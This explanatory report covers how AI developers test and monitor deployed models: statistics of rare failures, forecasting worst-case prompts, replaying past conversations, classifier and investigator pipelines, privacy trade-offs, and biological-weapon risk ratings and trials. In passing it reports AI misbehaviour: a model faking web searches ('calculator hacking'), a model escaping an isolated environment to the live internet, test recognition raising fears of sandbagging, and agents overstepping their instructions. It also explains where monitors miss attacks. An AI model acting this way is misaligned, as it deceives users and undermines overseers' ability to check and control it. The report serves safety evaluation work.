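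A released product also keeps changing. OpenAI (2026) amended the system card for GPT-6 Astra twice in late September, once because it had updated some of its alignment tests and once to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has very different opportunities to do harm from an assistant that answers one question, even when both use the same weights. Even without a new product, developers change the instructions they give their models from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next.

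A capability score does not measure how many people will try to misuse the model. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A capability test helps estimate only that chance, which also depends on the attacker's skill and the developer's safeguards. If a model becomes famous for finding security flaws, attempts could rise tenfold without any change in its score.

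### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in 10 million. A developer tests it on 10,000 conversations drawn at random from real use. The expected number of failures is 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.001, so about 999 times out of 1,000 the developer will see none. After release, the model fails about 100 times in a billion conversations.

A test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand conversations without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would still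 contain about 300,000 failures.

| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure | Upper bound on the rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 in 10 million |

Thirty million tests would be slow and expensive, and a person or a program would have to check every answer. Even then, the bound holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

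Red-teamers choose difficult prompts instead of sampling at random, so they can find rare failures faster. But if 10 of 1,000 prompts written to cause failures succeed, developers still can't tell how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. Jones and colleagues add that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and, if it covers the wrong kinds of prompts, can miss ones that do occur.

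### Forecasting the worst request from a small sample

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a request will produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Normally a tester reads one answer to each request and records whether the model failed. A request that makes the model fail once in a million tries and one that makes it fail once in a hundred will probably both pass a single test, but the second is much more worrying.

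They then look at how the most dangerous requests get worse as the sample grows. Call p(n) the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. It is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst request among n. They convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line:

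ln(1/n) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the worst request in 100 succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. The worst request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would have predicted that a larger set contains a request that works fairly often, even though the model might never have failed in the test.

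To test whether real models follow such a line, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model's output probabilities.

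The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

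The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over every request, where p is that request's chance of producing a failure. This chance can be high even when no single request looks dangerous. If an attacker sends 100,000 different requests, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

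These results are useful, but they come from a favourable setting. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not change tactics when they failed, whereas real attackers do. The experiments also covered an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests is an increase of six. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but small errors in its slope would greatly change the forecast. In the invented example, the worst request in a billion is predicted to succeed 45% of the time. If the exponent shrank by a fifth instead of a third at each step, the prediction would be 9%.

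The method also works only for behaviours that someone has already defined, so it cannot reveal unforeseen kinds of failure. It may be more useful after release, when a developer could keep recalculating the highest elicitation probability from real traffic. This would reduce the mismatch between test requests and real ones, and the developer could use the result to estimate how long the model can stay in use at low risk.

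### Testing a new model on old conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from records of real use. OpenAI has done this for some time with what it calls Challenging Prompts, requests from past conversations that led an earlier model to misbehave. They show how a new model handles known problems, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in use, because OpenAI selects them for difficulty.

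Williams and colleagues instead take a random set of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. These counts are used to forecast how often the known kinds will occur after release. The same grader then checks real conversations with the released model, so anyone with the figures can see how accurate the forecast was.

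They tried this on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the procedure after the model came out. The kinds ranged from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use.

Where a rate changed by at least half and both methods could make a prediction, forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. The replayed conversations also largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

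Predicting the size of a rate was harder. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the method beat a naive forecast of no change, but on average it was no better. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours the naive forecast. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the method beat the naive forecast in 8 of those. This second comparison probably matters more for safety, since a developer mainly wants warning of changes.

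The method's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of replayed conversations showed that OpenAI could have caught it before that release.

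Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed, and a developer can't safely run an untested model on the live versions. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services. They then gave a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of real and simulated continuations. The judge picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The test covered coding work by OpenAI's own employees, for which the company had the full code. Customers' systems would be harder to reconstruct.

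Outsiders can make less accurate forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's recent data. They are still accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims about ordinary chat.

The method has more serious limits for the risks in safety frameworks. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of a million. Developers could sample suspicious conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. For example, if they pick a certain kind of conversation 100 times as often as random sampling would, they count each failure in it as a hundredth of a failure. OpenAI's LASER tool could help with the sampling, since it combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth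 evaluating, but developers can only oversample conversations they have.

The old conversations may not include any from people who intend harm. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attachments and users who had opted out of data use. Someone planning an attack has good reason to choose one of these options. If a new model has a dangerous ability that the old one lacked, people who want that ability may also never have asked the old model for it. The forecast is then least reliable for the releases that a capability threshold should catch.

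Developers can fill part of this gap by building tests from known failures. After incidents with a model built to work on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This approach is sensible for an agent that oversteps its instructions, because the developer can usually tolerate the first few cases and learn from them. It offers much less protection against a biological attack, because even the first case could be catastrophic.

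## How a risk category becomes a monitoring system

When a single successful attack could be catastrophic, a developer has to notice people working towards one before they succeed. To turn a risk category such as "biological weapons" from a heading in a policy document into a monitoring system, the developer needs rules precise enough to apply to a single conversation, software that applies them to every conversation, and people who decide what to do about the results. The stages are much the same for most kinds of misuse, and biology is a good example.

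### From a threat model to written rules

The work starts with a threat model, in which staff and outside specialists set out who might attempt an attack, what help they would need and where an AI model could supply it. They describe this as a set of scenarios, such as a novice with basic laboratory training who keeps trying and failing to grow a known pathogen. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model.

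If staff don't list a misuse scenario, nobody will write a rule or train a detector for it. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier models, and add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Policy staff then turn the scenarios into rules about text. The High threshold in biology concerns what a novice can achieve, but a monitor works on conversations and can't establish whether the user is a novice, so the rules have to describe requests and answers. A developer might allow explanations of how vaccines work and forbid instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. Dual-use help, such as advice on a failing bacterial culture, falls between the two. Hospital laboratories need this advice every day, but an attacker might also need it.

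OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are the public part of these rules, and anyone who breaks or circumvents them may lose access. Classifiers need much finer distinctions than these policies make. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The Forum thinks that defining harmless content as explicitly as harmful content helps a classifier learn the boundary between them.

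Written rules work worst on dual-use requests. If the rules forbid a wide range of requests, the system blocks vaccine researchers, but if the range is narrow, an attacker can get a good deal of help from permitted answers. Better wording can't remove this problem, because the same laboratory advice is useful to both people. Developers reduce the problem by giving vetted users more freedom, which makes the decision depend more on who is asking and less on the text of the request.

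### Automated screening

A classifier applies the rules to the traffic. It can work from the user's request, the model's answer, the conversation so far, the account's past use or the model's internal activity. It produces a label or a probability, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system blocks the answer or passes the case on. The Frontier Model Forum describes three main designs:

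- A prompted classifier is a general language model with an instruction to say whether a text is harmful. Staff can set one up quickly and change it easily, but running it on every message is slow and expensive.
- A custom-trained classifier is a model that the developer has trained for this one task. It takes longer to build and usually costs less to run. It can also check an answer while the main model is still generating it, and stop it halfway.
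- A linear probe is a very simple classifier that works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It adds almost no delay and may pick up a problem that neither the request nor the answer reveals. Developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

All three can fail on cases unlike their training examples. With a lower cut-off, each flags more genuine cases but also more innocent ones.

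A stronger model then reviews what the classifier flags. It receives more context, such as the full conversation and the relevant rules, and gives a judgement with reasons that a person can check. OpenAI monitors its own agents in a similar order, with probes, then a reviewer model, then an investigating agent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The order saves computing power for cases that need a closer look.

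A reviewer model is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. If both treat any detailed question about a pathogen as suspicious, the reviewer will confirm most of the classifier's errors.

### Investigators, bans and the police

A human investigator receives the remaining cases, with the reviewer's reasons and whatever account history the developer has kept. For each case, the investigator closes it, keeps watching the account or takes action. The developer also uses these decisions as labels to correct the automated stages. At Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees assess flagged content when the classifier is not confident enough or the context is complex.

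People judge borderline cases better than classifiers do, at least for now, but they are slow. An investigator without training in microbiology may also be unable to tell a thesis from a weapons project. Some organisations haven't decided what to do after a monitor detects a problem. A participant in one of the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise found it unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been detected.

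The possible actions range from blocking one answer to ending a session or permanently banning a person or an organisation. An automated block takes effect before the user reads the answer, while a ban may come hours or days later, when the user already has useful instructions. In biology, preventing harm therefore depends mostly on blocking, and a ban mainly prevents further questions. Even a late ban can prevent most of the harm from an influence operation that needs months of posts. But a banned person may open another account, and a wrongly banned researcher loses a tool they need for work.

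In the most serious cases, the developer refers the matter to the police and hands over the case file. Ideally, this leads to an investigation by people with powers to search a house or question a suspect. Deciding when the evidence is strong enough for a referral is difficult. It is easier for child sexual abuse material, which lies outside the severe-risk frameworks, because possessing it is generally a crime in itself, so a confirmed match is already strong evidence. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators, building on its existing work to detect, block and report abuse. Asking why bacteria won't grow is not a crime, and a developer that reported everyone who asked would overwhelm the police with reports about students.

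Some cases enter the chain without a classifier flagging them. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it may also learn of safety incidents from employees, user complaints, regulators, the press and activity outside its own platforms. These reports are also one of the few ways to discover what the classifiers missed.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and in 100 of them someone wants help with a weapon. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any very rare kind of misuse. The classifier has 95% recall, so it flags 95 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. The reviewer model confirms 90% of the genuine cases it receives and 1% of the innocent ones.

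| Stage | Genuine cases | Innocent conversations | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | about 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

The last column is the precision at each stage. For a single filter with recall r and false-alarm rate f, where a share p of all conversations is genuine:

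precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When harmful conversations are very rare, most of a classifier's flags are false alarms, even if it catches every harmful conversation. If it wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, more than 99.9% of its flags can be false.

If an investigator needs ten minutes per case, the 1,086 confirmed cases take about 180 hours, a day's work for 23 people. Without the reviewer, the developer would need about 2,100 people. But the reviewer misses another nine or ten cases, which brings the total missed to 14 or 15 out of 100.

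The reviewer's 1% is an optimistic assumption because it has to hold for innocent conversations that the classifier has already flagged, which are the hardest to tell from genuine cases. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of them, investigators would face about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only 1 case in 118 would be genuine.

### What counts as evidence that monitoring works

In an appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives examples of evidence that could support a claim that "usage monitoring" will catch malicious users in time:

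- tests in which people and programs attack each detection and review mechanism, with a focus on precision and recall;
- response-time targets for the human monitoring teams, and the teams' record of meeting them;
- the time OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards;
- how far testers get in creating accounts without detection, relative to the resources they spend.

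The list is sensible, but OpenAI describes the items as illustrative and gives no values for them. The framework does require staff to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so targets may exist inside the company. There is no outside standard to adopt, and a participant in the NIST workshops complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".

OpenAI does not appear to publish a full set of these figures for customer misuse in any category. Detector results for biology are the main exception. Other published numbers concern related problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* gives a response time from September 2026, when one of OpenAI's own models reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person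 began to review it three minutes later. That is fast, but it is one incident in a system OpenAI fully controlled, with no customer privacy to consider.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attackers in an internal test recovered a model's hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average under the original safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, and in 0.2% under the updated safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra. This shows that OpenAI can publish a clear figure for a safeguard, but the figure measures how well the safeguards prevent an attack, not how often monitors detect one.

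Each measure on OpenAI's list can also make the monitoring look better than it is. Precision depends heavily on the mix of harmful and innocent conversations. The classifier from the example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but its precision on real traffic is about 0.1%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the mix is also given, and the false-alarm rate is much more useful. Response times cover only the cases that the monitor flagged. The time to fix a jailbreak is counted from when OpenAI learns of it, which may be long after someone began to use it.

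Recall is the figure outsiders most need and the hardest to obtain. Testers can measure it on attacks they write themselves, but real attackers may write differently. Measuring it on real traffic would require staff to find the cases the classifier missed, which in the example are five among 99.9 million unflagged conversations. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI takes a random 5% of its own agents' activity that passes the first screen and sends it for further review. Applying that policy to the example would mean rechecking about 5 million conversations a day to find one missed case every four days on average, assuming the recheck recognised it.

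### From flags to prevalence

Developers and regulators also want to know how common a kind of misuse is. The raw share of flagged conversations is a poor answer, because it mixes genuine cases with false alarms and leaves out the misses. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests and use a standard correction. If q is the share of conversations that the classifier flags, then:

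q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true share p gives:

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, the classifier flags 100,095 of 100 million conversations, so q is 0.00100095. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.001 and dividing by 0.949 gives roughly 0.000001, or 100 conversations, which is correct.

The correction worked because the example supplied the exact false-alarm rate. Suppose the developer believes the rate is 0.1% but it is really 0.101%, a relative error of about 1%. The classifier then flags about 101,095 conversations, and the formula estimates about 1,150 genuine cases, more than eleven times the true number. If the real rate is 0.099%, the formula gives an impossible count of about minus 950.

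The same error would hardly matter for a common kind of use. If 5% of conversations were about health, a classifier with the same error rates would misestimate their number by about 1,000 in 5 million.

More testing is of limited help. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within about 1% of its value, staff need roughly 10 million conversations that they know to be innocent. They need about a billion to reduce the uncertainty in the expected daily number of false alarms to 100, the number of genuine cases. By then the users, the model or the classifier will probably have changed, and the rate with them. Even if staff knew the rate perfectly, the daily number of false alarms would vary by about 300 through chance alone, three times the number of genuine cases they are trying to estimate.

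For rare misuse, it makes more sense to have people read every case that remains after both filters, count the genuine ones and divide by the combined recall. In the example, 86 confirmed cases divided by 0.855 again gives about 100. This removes false alarms from the calculation, but it still depends on recall, which nobody can measure well. An honest estimate of rare misuse would therefore be a minimum ("at least 86") with a wide and partly unknown margin above it. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant called recording this kind of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

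### Joining conversations into accounts, and accounts into groups

A single conversation is often too small a unit to judge. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an innocent user who has 300 conversations a month has about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once, so banning people after one flag would remove about a quarter of such users every month. The same user has about a 0.4% chance of being flagged three or more times. If the monitor flags 95% of conversations about building a weapon, someone who has five of them has a 99.9% chance of at least three flags. Counting flags by account therefore separates these two users far better than looking at each conversation alone.

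These calculations assume that the classifier's errors are independent, but for some users they won't be. A virologist's conversations resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags one may flag dozens. The account's history can also help an investigator recognize these errors, for example by showing two years of routine laboratory work around the flagged questions.

Analyzing conversations together can also reveal misuse that no single message shows. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers can miss a harmful project when its individual steps look benign. One example is adversarial distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers without permission to train another model. OpenAI explains that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also apply to attacks. Each request might be acceptable on its own, and only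 the volume and pattern reveal the purpose. OpenAI therefore combines classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts.

Investigators may also need to link several accounts, because one person can hold more than one and a group can share a project. But these links are often uncertain. Students at one university may share a network, a course and a set of homework questions, which can look like coordination. A mistaken link exposes innocent people to an investigation, so developers have good reason to require stronger evidence for linking accounts than for counting flags within a single account.

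### Clustering use without categories

All of this monitoring looks for things that someone has already defined. With Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, analysts don't decide in advance what to look for. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group, which the analysts then study. Chatterji and colleagues have since published aggregated findings about how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations, which found "calculator hacking", applied a related idea to the model's own behaviour.

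Clustering is good at finding uses that developers didn't expect. If thousands of people start using a model for a new kind of fraud, a cluster may appear before anyone has written a rule against that fraud. Developers can also compare the clusters with their classifiers' flags. For example, a high flag rate in a large cluster of thriller writers would suggest a fault in the classifier.

Clustering is a weak tool for detecting the rarest and most severe misuse. If the system hides any group of fewer than 1,000 conversations to protect privacy, the 100 people seeking a weapon would never appear as a group. They would probably end up inside a large one labelled something like "help with microbiology". Tamkin and colleagues call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", because smaller groups give more detail but make individuals easier to recognise. They also caution that patterns found with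 Clio may not hold for other AI systems, which have different abilities and users.

The two methods fit together fairly well. A developer can use clustering to find new kinds of misuse, then write a category, with rules and a classifier, for those that deserve one. For biological weapons, the developer has to start from the category, because a cluster would become visible only after hundreds of attempts.

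### What developers cannot observe

Each form of access puts different parts of this chain out of the developer's reach.

| Form of access | What the developer can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chat account with stored history | Conversations, past use, possible links between accounts | What the user does elsewhere |
| Business customer with no data retention | At most, each message as it passes through | Past conversations, and so any pattern over time |
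| Another company's product, or a reseller | That company's combined traffic | Who the end users are, unless the company passes this on |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing directly | All use |
| A second model trained on the first one's answers | The requests that produced the training data | All use of the second model |

Under a no-retention agreement, the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests or the model's answers. Depending on the contract, a classifier may still be able to block messages in real time, but investigators can't read them afterwards and can count flags over a month only if the system stored data about the flags themselves. Hospitals, banks and law firms have legitimate reasons to want such terms. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate for users who handle sensitive or classified information.

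When customers use a model through a reseller, thousands of people may look like one customer to the developer. A flag then identifies only the reseller, and banning it would cut off everyone who uses its product. The developer can ask the reseller to investigate, and OpenAI offers moderation tools for this purpose. But the reseller may be unable to share what it finds. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises of confidentiality to business customers can also block sharing.

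A company that hosts a model from downloaded weights can run its own detection, for example with the classifiers that Meta and Google publish. Someone who runs the model privately to do harm has no reason to install a classifier.

These gaps affect the case a developer has to make before release. OpenAI's framework allows three kinds of claim about malicious users: that the model withholds the dangerous help, that monitoring catches them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The developer has to establish at least one of these for every plausible route to severe harm. Where it can't monitor use, it has to rely on the other two, which are both hard to support for downloaded weights. A safeguards report that cites monitoring should therefore state what share of the model's use is monitored. OpenAI's list of evidence doesn't include this figure.

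### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and Rao and colleagues cite research predicting that models will handle more private information as they spread to uses such as therapy apps. Many users would object to a company's employees reading those conversations. The usual reply is that software does nearly all the reading. In the worked example, investigators open 1,086 of 100 million conversations, or about 1 in 92,000.

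That reply is fair but incomplete. Investigators open some 365,000 conversations of innocent people a year, about 92% of all the conversations they open. These people are disproportionately doctors, biologists, novelists and worried parents who had a good reason to ask about something frightening, and some of them may stop asking. Better filters would help them as much as they help security. If the reviewer model's false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, investigators would read about 100 innocent conversations a day instead of 1,000 and find just as many genuine cases.

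A broader worry is that a company able to search every conversation for one subject can search for any other, either by its own choice or because a government demands it. Written categories offer some protection because they can limit what staff may look for. Clustering has no built-in limit of this kind, although analysts see groups rather than individuals. OpenAI promises in its usage policies to monitor and enforce them "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes". Users largely have to trust that promise unless someone outside the company can inspect the process.

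Removing names only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's actions could help someone identify its user, even when the record contains only an anonymous identifier. Publishing only aggregated results is safer, but nobody can use them to ban a particular account or warn the police about a particular user.

The hardest disagreement is over how long to keep records. The Frontier Model Forum argues that logs are a cheap way to find patterns that real-time detection missed and to learn where classifiers fail, but it accepts that comprehensive logging raises serious privacy concerns. A developer could delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. This would protect most users' privacy, and it is probably the best compromise for ordinary misuse. But if the classifier missed the conversations that led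 up to an attack, the developer would have deleted them by the time anyone learned of the attack.

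## Monitoring for biological and chemical weapons misuse

Developers have built the most complete version of this chain for biological weapons, and OpenAI has published test results for several parts of it. Even so, developers can learn very little from real use about whether a biology rating is correct.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI rates a model High if it can help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and Critical if it can help experts make new ones or can carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI expects High models to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely, and thinks the new threats it associates with Critical could kill millions of people.

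Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a CB-1 model can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-2 model as one that functionally replaces the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

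OpenAI's High threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1, but its Critical threshold differs more from CB-2. A model that could operate a laboratory and make a known pathogen unaided would be Critical at OpenAI, but might not reach CB-2 because it had not invented anything. Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons in 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so "not CB-2" may mean something slightly different before and after the change.

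Both companies put chemical weapons in the same category as biological ones. OpenAI uses its biology tests to rate the whole category, because a biological attack could be worse. A model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology could therefore get too low a rating.

### Ratings since 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but applied the rating as a precaution, because its earlier models had been "on the cusp" and several small improvements had added up. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT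 Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI's case for releasing a model depended on safeguards and not just on the model's lack of ability.

OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. The rating has since become normal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in the family, including the cheapest, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports it for both GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic's mid-range models have moved the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but it treats the next version, Sonnet 5.5, as CB-1, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

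The harder question now is whether any model has reached the upper thresholds. Anthropic decided in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of its system card, *Claude Fable 5*. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that OpenAI's newest models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident.

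| Model | Release | Rating in biology and chemistry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August 2025 | High, as a precaution | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 "likely crossed" | *CB Threat Models* |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | *Claude Fable 5* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | OpenAI |
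| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | Infobae |

### What the tests ask

Many of the questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used 350 virology problems, some with images, from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%, so the test could not distinguish a model that might be High from one that OpenAI had never considered High. For another test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing set and made them open-ended. Each question gives a common laboratory protocol with a serious error and the result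 of following it, and the task is to fix the protocol. Every model scored below the median PhD scientist's 42%.

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours using a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields considerably. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, partly because the model gave wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

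OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested novices on written tasks. OpenAI gave contractors with no biology background hour-long quizzes about two dangerous agents. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could not rule out a small or moderate one. Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without a version of Claude without safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

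Tests for the upper threshold are newer and harder to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of them. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms, with no guidance once it had started. The project would take weeks in reality. This test comes closest to OpenAI's condition about making a weapon without people, but OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. In another, two pandemic experts tried to get the model to suggest new threats by using vague prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They found it weak at combining known ideas into new ones.

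That is reassuring, though two experts are a small sample. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* observes that Anthropic's CB-2 judgement also relies heavily on manual tests. Mowshowitz also worries about deliberate underperformance, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. This control group reasonably approximates the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold.

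The participants used a harmless virus in tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise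 the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence against an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few had finished.

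The trial also overlapped with the first precautionary ratings. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks, with the safety classifiers off. The result neither confirms nor refutes those ratings, because the estimate is too uncertain and the tasks covered only part of what an attacker would need to do. In the trial, however, models that beat experts on written tests helped novices much less in the lab than those scores might suggest.

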